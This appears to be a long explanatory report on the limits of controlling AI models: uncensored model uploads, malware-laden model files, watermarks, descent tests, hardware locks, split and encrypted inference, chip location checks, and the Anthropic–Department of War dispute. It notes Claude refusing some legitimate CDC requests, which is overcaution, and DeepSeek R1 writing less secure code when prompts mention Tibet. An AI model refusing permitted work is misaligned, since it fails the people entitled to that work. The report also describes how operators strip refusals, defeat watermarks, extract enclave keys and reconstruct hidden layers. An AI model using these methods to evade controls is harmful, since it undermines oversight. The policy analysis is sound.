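The tags only roughly indicate which models are dangerous. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) advertises models that answer questions on censored topics but, according to the company, still refuse harmful requests. Other uploaders may remove refusals without using these tags.

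In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader's other models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that, according to the uploader, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users must accept conditions before downloading that version. A different uploader's version also remained available, although its description said it was "built for offensive cybersecurity" and had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it removed one model and left the others.

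One possible explanation is that the policy depends on what a model is designed for, and a name is the easiest evidence of that. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, faces a similar problem. Its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy allows code that is useful for both attack and defence because security researchers learn from it. For AI tools that could make banned images, *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists factors GitHub considers, including how a project is configured, how its makers market it and which sites it links to. This is fairer than banning every tool that someone could misuse, but an uploader can change the description without changing the model.

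Checking for hidden malware is easier because the judgment is technical. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model pages on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five that contained malicious files. The files hid a program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer. People had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and one copy was still available from Ollama's library. Two of the five were advertised as "uncensored", so people who look for such models may themselves become victims.

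### Mirrors and existing copies

People who have a copy of a deleted model can upload it again. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model hub Civitai banned models that imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai's users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and that more than 5,000 of them were on Hugging Face.

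The uploaders gave the models uninformative names such as "Test model", so moderators who searched Hugging Face only for suspicious names, such as those of celebrities, would have missed them. The uploaders also built a separate website where users could look up a deleted model and find the new copy.

Moderators could also have checked each file's *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Civitai identified files by their hashes, and researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of the deleted files with their hashes. 404 Media used that list to trace the copies. A hub could use such a list to block exact copies automatically, but even a tiny change to a file gives it a different hash.

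Some people have started to save copies of language models in case the originals are deleted. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, describes a members-only archive that uses BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another instead of from a central server. On 30 November 2026, the archive listed 33 items, 23 of them modified to remove refusals. The original pages were all still on Hugging Face.

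No company can delete a file from the computers of all the archive's members, but a BitTorrent copy stays available only as long as somebody keeps sharing it. The archive gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model that only one person holds, which suggests that losing files is a concern. People have to apply or be invited to join. For now, the archive is tiny compared with Hugging Face's collection and much harder to use.

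Delisting can reduce casual use even when it cannot remove every copy of a model. About 5,000 of the 50,000 models deleted from Civitai turned up on Hugging Face. More copies may exist elsewhere, but anyone who wanted one had to know where to look. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering modified models to everyone is a different matter. Removal works best when it is quick, because each earlier download creates another copy that someone can share.

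Gomes (2026) warns in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may push people towards places with even less oversight. A public hub at least lets researchers count models, read their descriptions and report them. His argument applies more to broad restrictions on open weights than to the removal of a model advertised for attacks. He offers evidence that people get around controls on AI chips, but does not measure what happens when a hub removes a model.

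### Legitimate uses of models without refusals

People also have lawful reasons to want these models. Security researchers may need a model to write an attack so they can test a defence, and researchers who study refusals need to compare a model with and without them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). He has an interest in saying so, and download counts don't show why people want the models. But Woodward, who worries about the risks, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate flaws.

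People making this argument often cite Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) explains that hosted models had failed because the work involved submitting large amounts of real attack data. According to *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials it mentioned, inside the company.

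The Hugging Face case is a strong argument for being able to self-host a model, but a weaker one for removing its refusals. Hugging Face called its model GLM-5.2 and did not describe it as altered. Defenders could test in advance whether the ordinary model does the job before looking for one without safeguards.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards do not justify the risks, because nobody can control the models after release. Andrew Arditi, whose research on refusals made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He would like researchers to find ways to customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards. A hub could also limit some models to identified researchers, but could not stop them from sharing copies.

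### Licences and their enforcement

Developers also set conditions through model licences, many of which include an acceptable use policy listing forbidden uses. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined ten leading developers in 2023. All ten published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Several of the ten mainly offered hosted models, where enforcement is much easier because the company can close a user's account.

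A developer whose model licence forbids hacking cannot see whether someone breaks that rule on a private server. Truth Social, by contrast, ran a public website that anyone could inspect, and it published its source code after a legal threat over Mastodon's licence. A model developer may still be able to act when someone uploads a modified copy to a hub. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face accepts takedown notices about intellectual property. A developer with a valid claim could therefore get the public copy removed, but if the uploader files a valid objection, the developer has 14 US business days to take legal action.

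Licence terms can also get lost when people copy a model. The BitTorrent archive lists four compressed versions of a Qwen model under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, even though their original pages say the base model's licence applies.

Regulation doesn't necessarily make up for this. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant.

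### Watermarks added during generation

Anyone enforcing a licence or investigating misuse must first identify the model involved. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that makes this possible. In the simplest kind, the program that runs the model adds the pattern to the text the model produces.

In a common design, the program uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into a favoured group and the rest, and makes a new division before each token. It then slightly raises the probability of the favoured tokens. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count how many favoured tokens the text contains and calculate:

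z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of those in the favoured group, and γ is the share of tokens that the program favours each time. z measures how far g is from the count expected by chance. If the program favours half of the tokens, a 200-token text without a watermark should contain about 100 favoured ones. A text with 140 would have a z of about 5.7, which has far less than a one-in-a-million probability of happening by chance.

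A hosting company can add this watermark to everything its model writes. The operator of a self-hosted model can avoid it by switching to a program that doesn't add it, because the watermark doesn't change the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish these methods from watermarks that developers build into the weights.

### Watermarks in the weights

A developer can train a model to respond to a secret prompt in an unusual way. If a suspicious service gives that response to the prompt, it is probably running the developer's model. This test works even if the investigator can only send prompts to the model. Another method adds a faint pattern of random numbers to the weights. An investigator who has the weights and knows the pattern can check for it.

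Such a watermark usually identifies the model, not the person who used it, because everyone downloads the same file. A developer could mark each copy differently. During a limited early release, this might help trace a leaked copy to the partner who received it, but it wouldn't help when anyone can download the model anonymously.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can weaken either kind of watermark. Casper and colleagues report that, according to surveys of the field, it is still difficult to make a watermark both robust and hard to notice. A stronger pattern is harder to erase but easier to find, and it may affect the model's answers. A secret response is a learned behaviour, so fine-tuning may undo it as it undoes refusals. But the operator does not know the secret prompt, so they may be unable to tell whether the response is gone.

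A watermark would also have to survive quantization, which makes a model smaller by rounding its weights. In the Ollama survey, 72% of the model formats recorded stored weights in only 4 bits. Rounding this coarse could disturb a faint watermark even if the operator wasn't trying to remove it.

### Tests of whether one model descends from another

Researchers can sometimes establish a model's origin without a watermark. Training normally begins with random weights, so the weights of two models trained separately should be no more alike than chance and similar training would make them. A fine-tuned copy begins with its parent's weights and usually keeps much of their structure. Researchers can measure the similarity between two models and calculate how likely it would be if they had been trained separately. Casper and colleagues also describe methods for reconstructing the family tree of many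 models from their weights alone.

Unlike watermarks, these tests do not require the developer to prepare before release, and they add no mark that an operator could find and remove. Removing refusals takes little training, so the altered model should keep most of its parent's structure. Longer retraining would make the relationship harder to detect. An operator can also rearrange some of a model's internal parts without changing its answers, so a reliable test has to allow for deliberate disguise.

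Descent tests need the weights of both models, so they work on files on a hub but not on models on a private server. They also miss copying done by training one model on another's answers. For example, comparing weights would link DeepSeek's distilled models to Qwen and Llama, but not to R1, whose answers they were trained on.

| Method | What an investigator needs | How an operator could defeat it |
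|---|---|---|
| Watermark added during generation | The text and the secret key | Use a program that does not add it |
| Secret response trained into the weights | The secret prompt and a way to question the model | Fine-tune until the response disappears |
| Secret pattern in the weights | The pattern and the model's weights | Fine-tune or alter the weights until the pattern is too faint |
| Test of descent | The weights of both models | Retrain heavily, disguise the structure, or train a different model on the first one's answers |

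Developers can also keep cryptographic records that prove how they trained a model. A company could use these to check that a supplier's model is what the supplier claims, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin would have no reason to provide them.

Gomes notes that tracing can connect an output to its source but cannot prevent misuse. Tracing may be most immediately useful to model hubs. Hugging Face could compare new uploads with models it has already removed and find renamed copies, even if their hashes have changed. But comparing weights on a hub with over 3 million models would take far more work than comparing hashes. A match would show only that a model belonged to the GLM-5.3 family, for example, and moderators would still have to decide whether that version broke the rules.

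## Hardware locks, split models and closed models on customers' servers

Developers give up almost all control over the copies when they publish a model's weights, but if they keep the weights on their own servers, they lose customers who can't send their data elsewhere, such as armies and some banks. Casper and colleagues describe three technical ways to serve these customers without handing over a freely usable model: locking the weights to particular chips, splitting the model between two computers, and computing on encrypted weights. Companies also install closed models on customers' systems and rely mainly on contracts.

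### Weights that only an approved chip can unlock

Encrypting a weights file protects it on the disk. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the computer can then copy them from its memory. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a chip that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. A developer could use one as follows:

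1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the file to the customer and keeps the decryption key.
3. When the customer starts the model, the chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result with its built-in key. This signed report is called *remote attestation*.
4. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.
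5. If both are correct, the server sends the decryption key to the protected area, where the chip unlocks the weights.

The approved software can include an external filter. Removing the filter would change the software's hash, and the developer's server would then withhold the key. This makes the filter much harder to remove than on an ordinary open-weight model, where disabling it is trivial. If the machine has to request a new key every month, the developer can also cut off a customer by refusing to send one.

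The operator can still try jailbreaks, give the model documents to read, and save its answers. With enough answers, they could train another model to imitate the locked one, much as DeepSeek trained its distilled models on R1's answers.

This protection slows models only slightly. In benchmarks that the company Phala published in 2024, the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and the largest model hardly at all. Casper and colleagues are more concerned about the need for specialised hardware, which smaller developers may be unable to afford, and about maintaining such a system as models change. They think hardware locking could be useful for safety only in niche applications.

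The main weakness is physical access. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to observe data travelling between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, including some of the keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips.

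Intel and AMD do not promise to stop attackers who can physically tamper with a machine. This limit is reasonable when the chip sits in a guarded data centre and the customer wants protection from other users. But a model lock has to withstand the machine's own operator, who has unlimited time to break it. If one operator extracts the weights and publishes them, anyone can use the model as an ordinary open-weight model.

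### A model split between two computers

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which works on the numbers produced by the one before. A developer can keep some of these layers on its own server:

output = f₃(f₂(f₁(input)))

Here f₁ and f₃ are the groups of layers on the operator's machine, and f₂ is the group that stays with the developer. For each new token, the operator's machine runs f₁ and sends the resulting numbers to the developer's server, which runs f₂ and sends its results back. The operator's machine then runs f₃ to finish the calculation.

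The operator cannot generate anything without the developer, which can count requests and close accounts. However, the operator holds the weights of f₁ and f₃ and may be able to suppress refusals by changing them.

Exchanging data also slows the model. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes at least 25 seconds longer than it would on one machine. Casper and colleagues call some of this overhead a fundamental limitation of split models, though researchers are working on sending less data or fewer messages.

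An operator can also try to steal the missing layers by recording their inputs and outputs and training a replacement. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct a small private portion of a small model. Nobody yet knows how much harder the attack becomes as models get larger or developers hide a greater share of the layers. A developer can hide more layers to be safe, but it then does more of the computing itself, until the arrangement differs little from a hosted model.

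### Computing on encrypted weights

*Homomorphic encryption* makes it possible to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If Enc(a) is the encrypted form of a number a, then:

Enc(a) + Enc(b) = Enc(a + b)

Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a × b)

Inference is mostly additions and multiplications, which can be done on encrypted numbers, so in principle an operator could run a language model without seeing its weights. In the version that Casper and colleagues describe, the developer releases an encrypted model, but only the developer can encrypt inputs for it. The operator sends a prompt to the developer, receives an encrypted version and runs the model on their own machine. In the usual schemes, the answer is also encrypted, and the key that decrypts it would also decrypt the weights, so the developer has to decrypt the answer as well.

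This gives the developer nearly as much control as hosting the model, since it can read, filter and refuse every request. But it doesn't help a customer who wants to keep its data private, and the customer has to pay for the computing.

The method is also far too slow for leading models. Encrypted numbers take up much more space than ordinary ones, and each multiplication adds random noise that the program must keep under control. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, about 15,000 times as many as a model with 50 million.

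The encryption itself can be flawed. In 2021, the cryptographers Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that someone who saw decrypted results from a popular scheme could recover its secret key. A user of such a model would have to see decrypted results. Adding noise to the results can prevent this attack but makes them somewhat less accurate.

### Location checks and expiring licences

Other proposals would put controls in the chip itself, so that they applied to any model it ran. The simplest is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

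distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the signing key and answering from another machine. The check also doesn't reveal what the chip is doing.

An expiring licence would go further. The chip would need a signed file from the manufacturer or a regulator to run for a set time or do a set amount of computing, and it would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. An operator could load a new licence without connecting the chip to the internet, so this could work even in an isolated data centre. The chip would need a reliable clock or counter, which an attacker with physical access might tamper with.

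Location checks are closer to widespread use. American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of export-controlled AI chips. Gomes cites one smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months before American authorities broke it up. As introduced, the bill gave companies 180 days after it became law to equip export-controlled chips with location verification. By December 2025, Nvidia had built location verification software, but customers could choose whether to install it.

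Gomes wants governments to use chips to supervise how people run open-weight models, as well as to check where the chips are. He favours designs such as FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which chips could prove what they were doing and enforce agreed limits. This is still a proposal, and Gomes recognises that existing chips are an obstacle. Their owners could keep using them without the new controls.

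A chip also probably could not detect the changes to a model that matter most. To deter people from removing refusals, Gomes suggests logging training runs and limiting the computing that unapproved programs can do. But he cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on just ten examples, at a cost of under $0.20, compromised the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model. A limit strict enough to prevent so little training would also interfere with ordinary work. These controls are better suited to detecting very large training runs or the use of thousands of chips.

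### Claude on the US Defense Department's systems

The best public evidence about a closed model on a customer's systems comes from a legal dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026, the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. That March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep its products out of military systems, and Anthropic sued.

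The lawsuits required both sides to explain how much control Anthropic still had. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations for the department, wrote in March that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replied that there was "no back door or remote kill switch". The company said its staff could not log in to change or stop a running model, could not send it undisclosed updates and had no access to any system that monitored it. Anthropic engineers with security clearance could work on an installed model only with the department's permission and supervision.

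Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California largely accepted this account in August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut. According to the order, Anthropic had far less control over the model than it has over its public service.

| Control | Claude on Anthropic's servers | Claude Gov on the department's systems |
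|---|---|---|
| Safety training | In the weights | In the weights, tailored to government work |
| Automated monitoring | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Gives prompts risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Access to prompts | Anthropic keeps some data, including 30 days of Fable 5 use | None for Anthropic |
| Usage policy | Anthropic can close an account | A contract that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means |
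| Changing the model | Anthropic can change it for all users | Anthropic can only supply a new model, which the department tests first |
| Switching it off | Anthropic can do so, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026 | Only those who run the system can do so |

If the department had used Claude for surveillance that the contract prohibited, Anthropic might never have found out. The remaining technical safeguard was the model's own training, which could also lead it to refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it and its partners to fix the problem.

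### From an off switch to the next version

The government's argument changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers then said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that Anthropic might instead supply a "poisoned" update.

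A poisoned update is harder to rule out. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. CrowdStrike, for example, found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet. Lin accepted that many technology suppliers could try to hide something in an update, but she found no reason to think that Anthropic would. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

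Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second, broader law, and the company challenged this designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and consider that the model was unpredictable, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. The court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. The majority answered Anthropic's point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

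The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges did not have to find that Anthropic could access a running system or had bad intentions. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only deceptive acts and did not apply to a company that openly enforced its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

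The two courts applied different laws, so their rulings do not conflict legally. They are also compatible on the technical question. A customer who keeps an installed model unchanged is largely free of its developer's control, but AI is improving so quickly that few customers will want to keep the same model for long. The developer regains some influence whenever a customer asks for a newer one.

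### Google's offer for isolated data centres

Since August 2025, Google has let customers run its Gemini models in their own data centres on Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software. One version is *air-gapped*, with no connection to Google or the internet. As with Claude Gov, the developer cannot monitor an air-gapped model or switch it off remotely, and the customer controls the process for updating it.

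Google's offer also includes a hardware lock. Gemini can run on Nvidia chips with a trusted execution environment, which Nvidia advertises as keeping the customer's prompts private and preventing the customer from copying or tampering with Google's model. The lock mainly protects Google's weights from theft. It also makes Gemini's refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning, but Google still cannot see what an air-gapped customer asks.

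Safety therefore depends a lot on who the customer is. Anthropic and Google can choose which organisations they supply, check them and sign contracts that a court can enforce.

### Why a lock cannot protect public weights

Hardware locks, split models and encrypted computation all work by keeping the weights secret. Once the unprotected weights are public, an operator can use them instead of any locked version the developer offers later.

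Casper and colleagues don't count these methods as open-weight releases because users cannot run the full model on their own. They suggest using the methods for a trial period before publishing the weights, which would be a more controlled version of the two-week delay Z.ai imposed on GLM-5.3. A developer could also keep its strongest models locked permanently, but this would help only until open-weight models caught up.

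Controls in chips, by contrast, don't depend on keeping the weights secret. A chip with an expired licence would block GLM-5.3 just as it would block a closed model. But such controls would probably apply mainly to data-centre chips, so they would miss smaller models that run on ordinary computers.

### Who would control the locks

A lock that lets a developer or government stop dangerous uses also lets them stop legitimate ones. Whoever issues licences for chips could withhold them from a political opponent, a commercial rival or a whole country. Hackers who stole the signing keys might be able to do the same.

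Few countries would have any say in this. Gomes reports that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the graphics chips that AI requires, and that China and the United States have almost half of those regions. The United States alone has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large clusters of AI chips. For many other countries, open-weight models are one of the few ways to use advanced AI without depending on a foreign company. Gomes therefore opposes restricting the models themselves and wants an international body, loosely comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee controls on hardware. He acknowledges that such controls raise questions about civil liberties. A chip that reports what it is running could expose journalists and dissidents as well as criminals.

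Governments already distrust hardware that someone else might control. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over whether its H20 chip contained a back door. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would help hackers and hostile actors. The US Defense Department was also unwilling to rely on Claude when it thought Anthropic might be able to switch it off. Countries that bought chips with a real off switch would have a stronger reason to object, and to look for suppliers whose chips lacked one.
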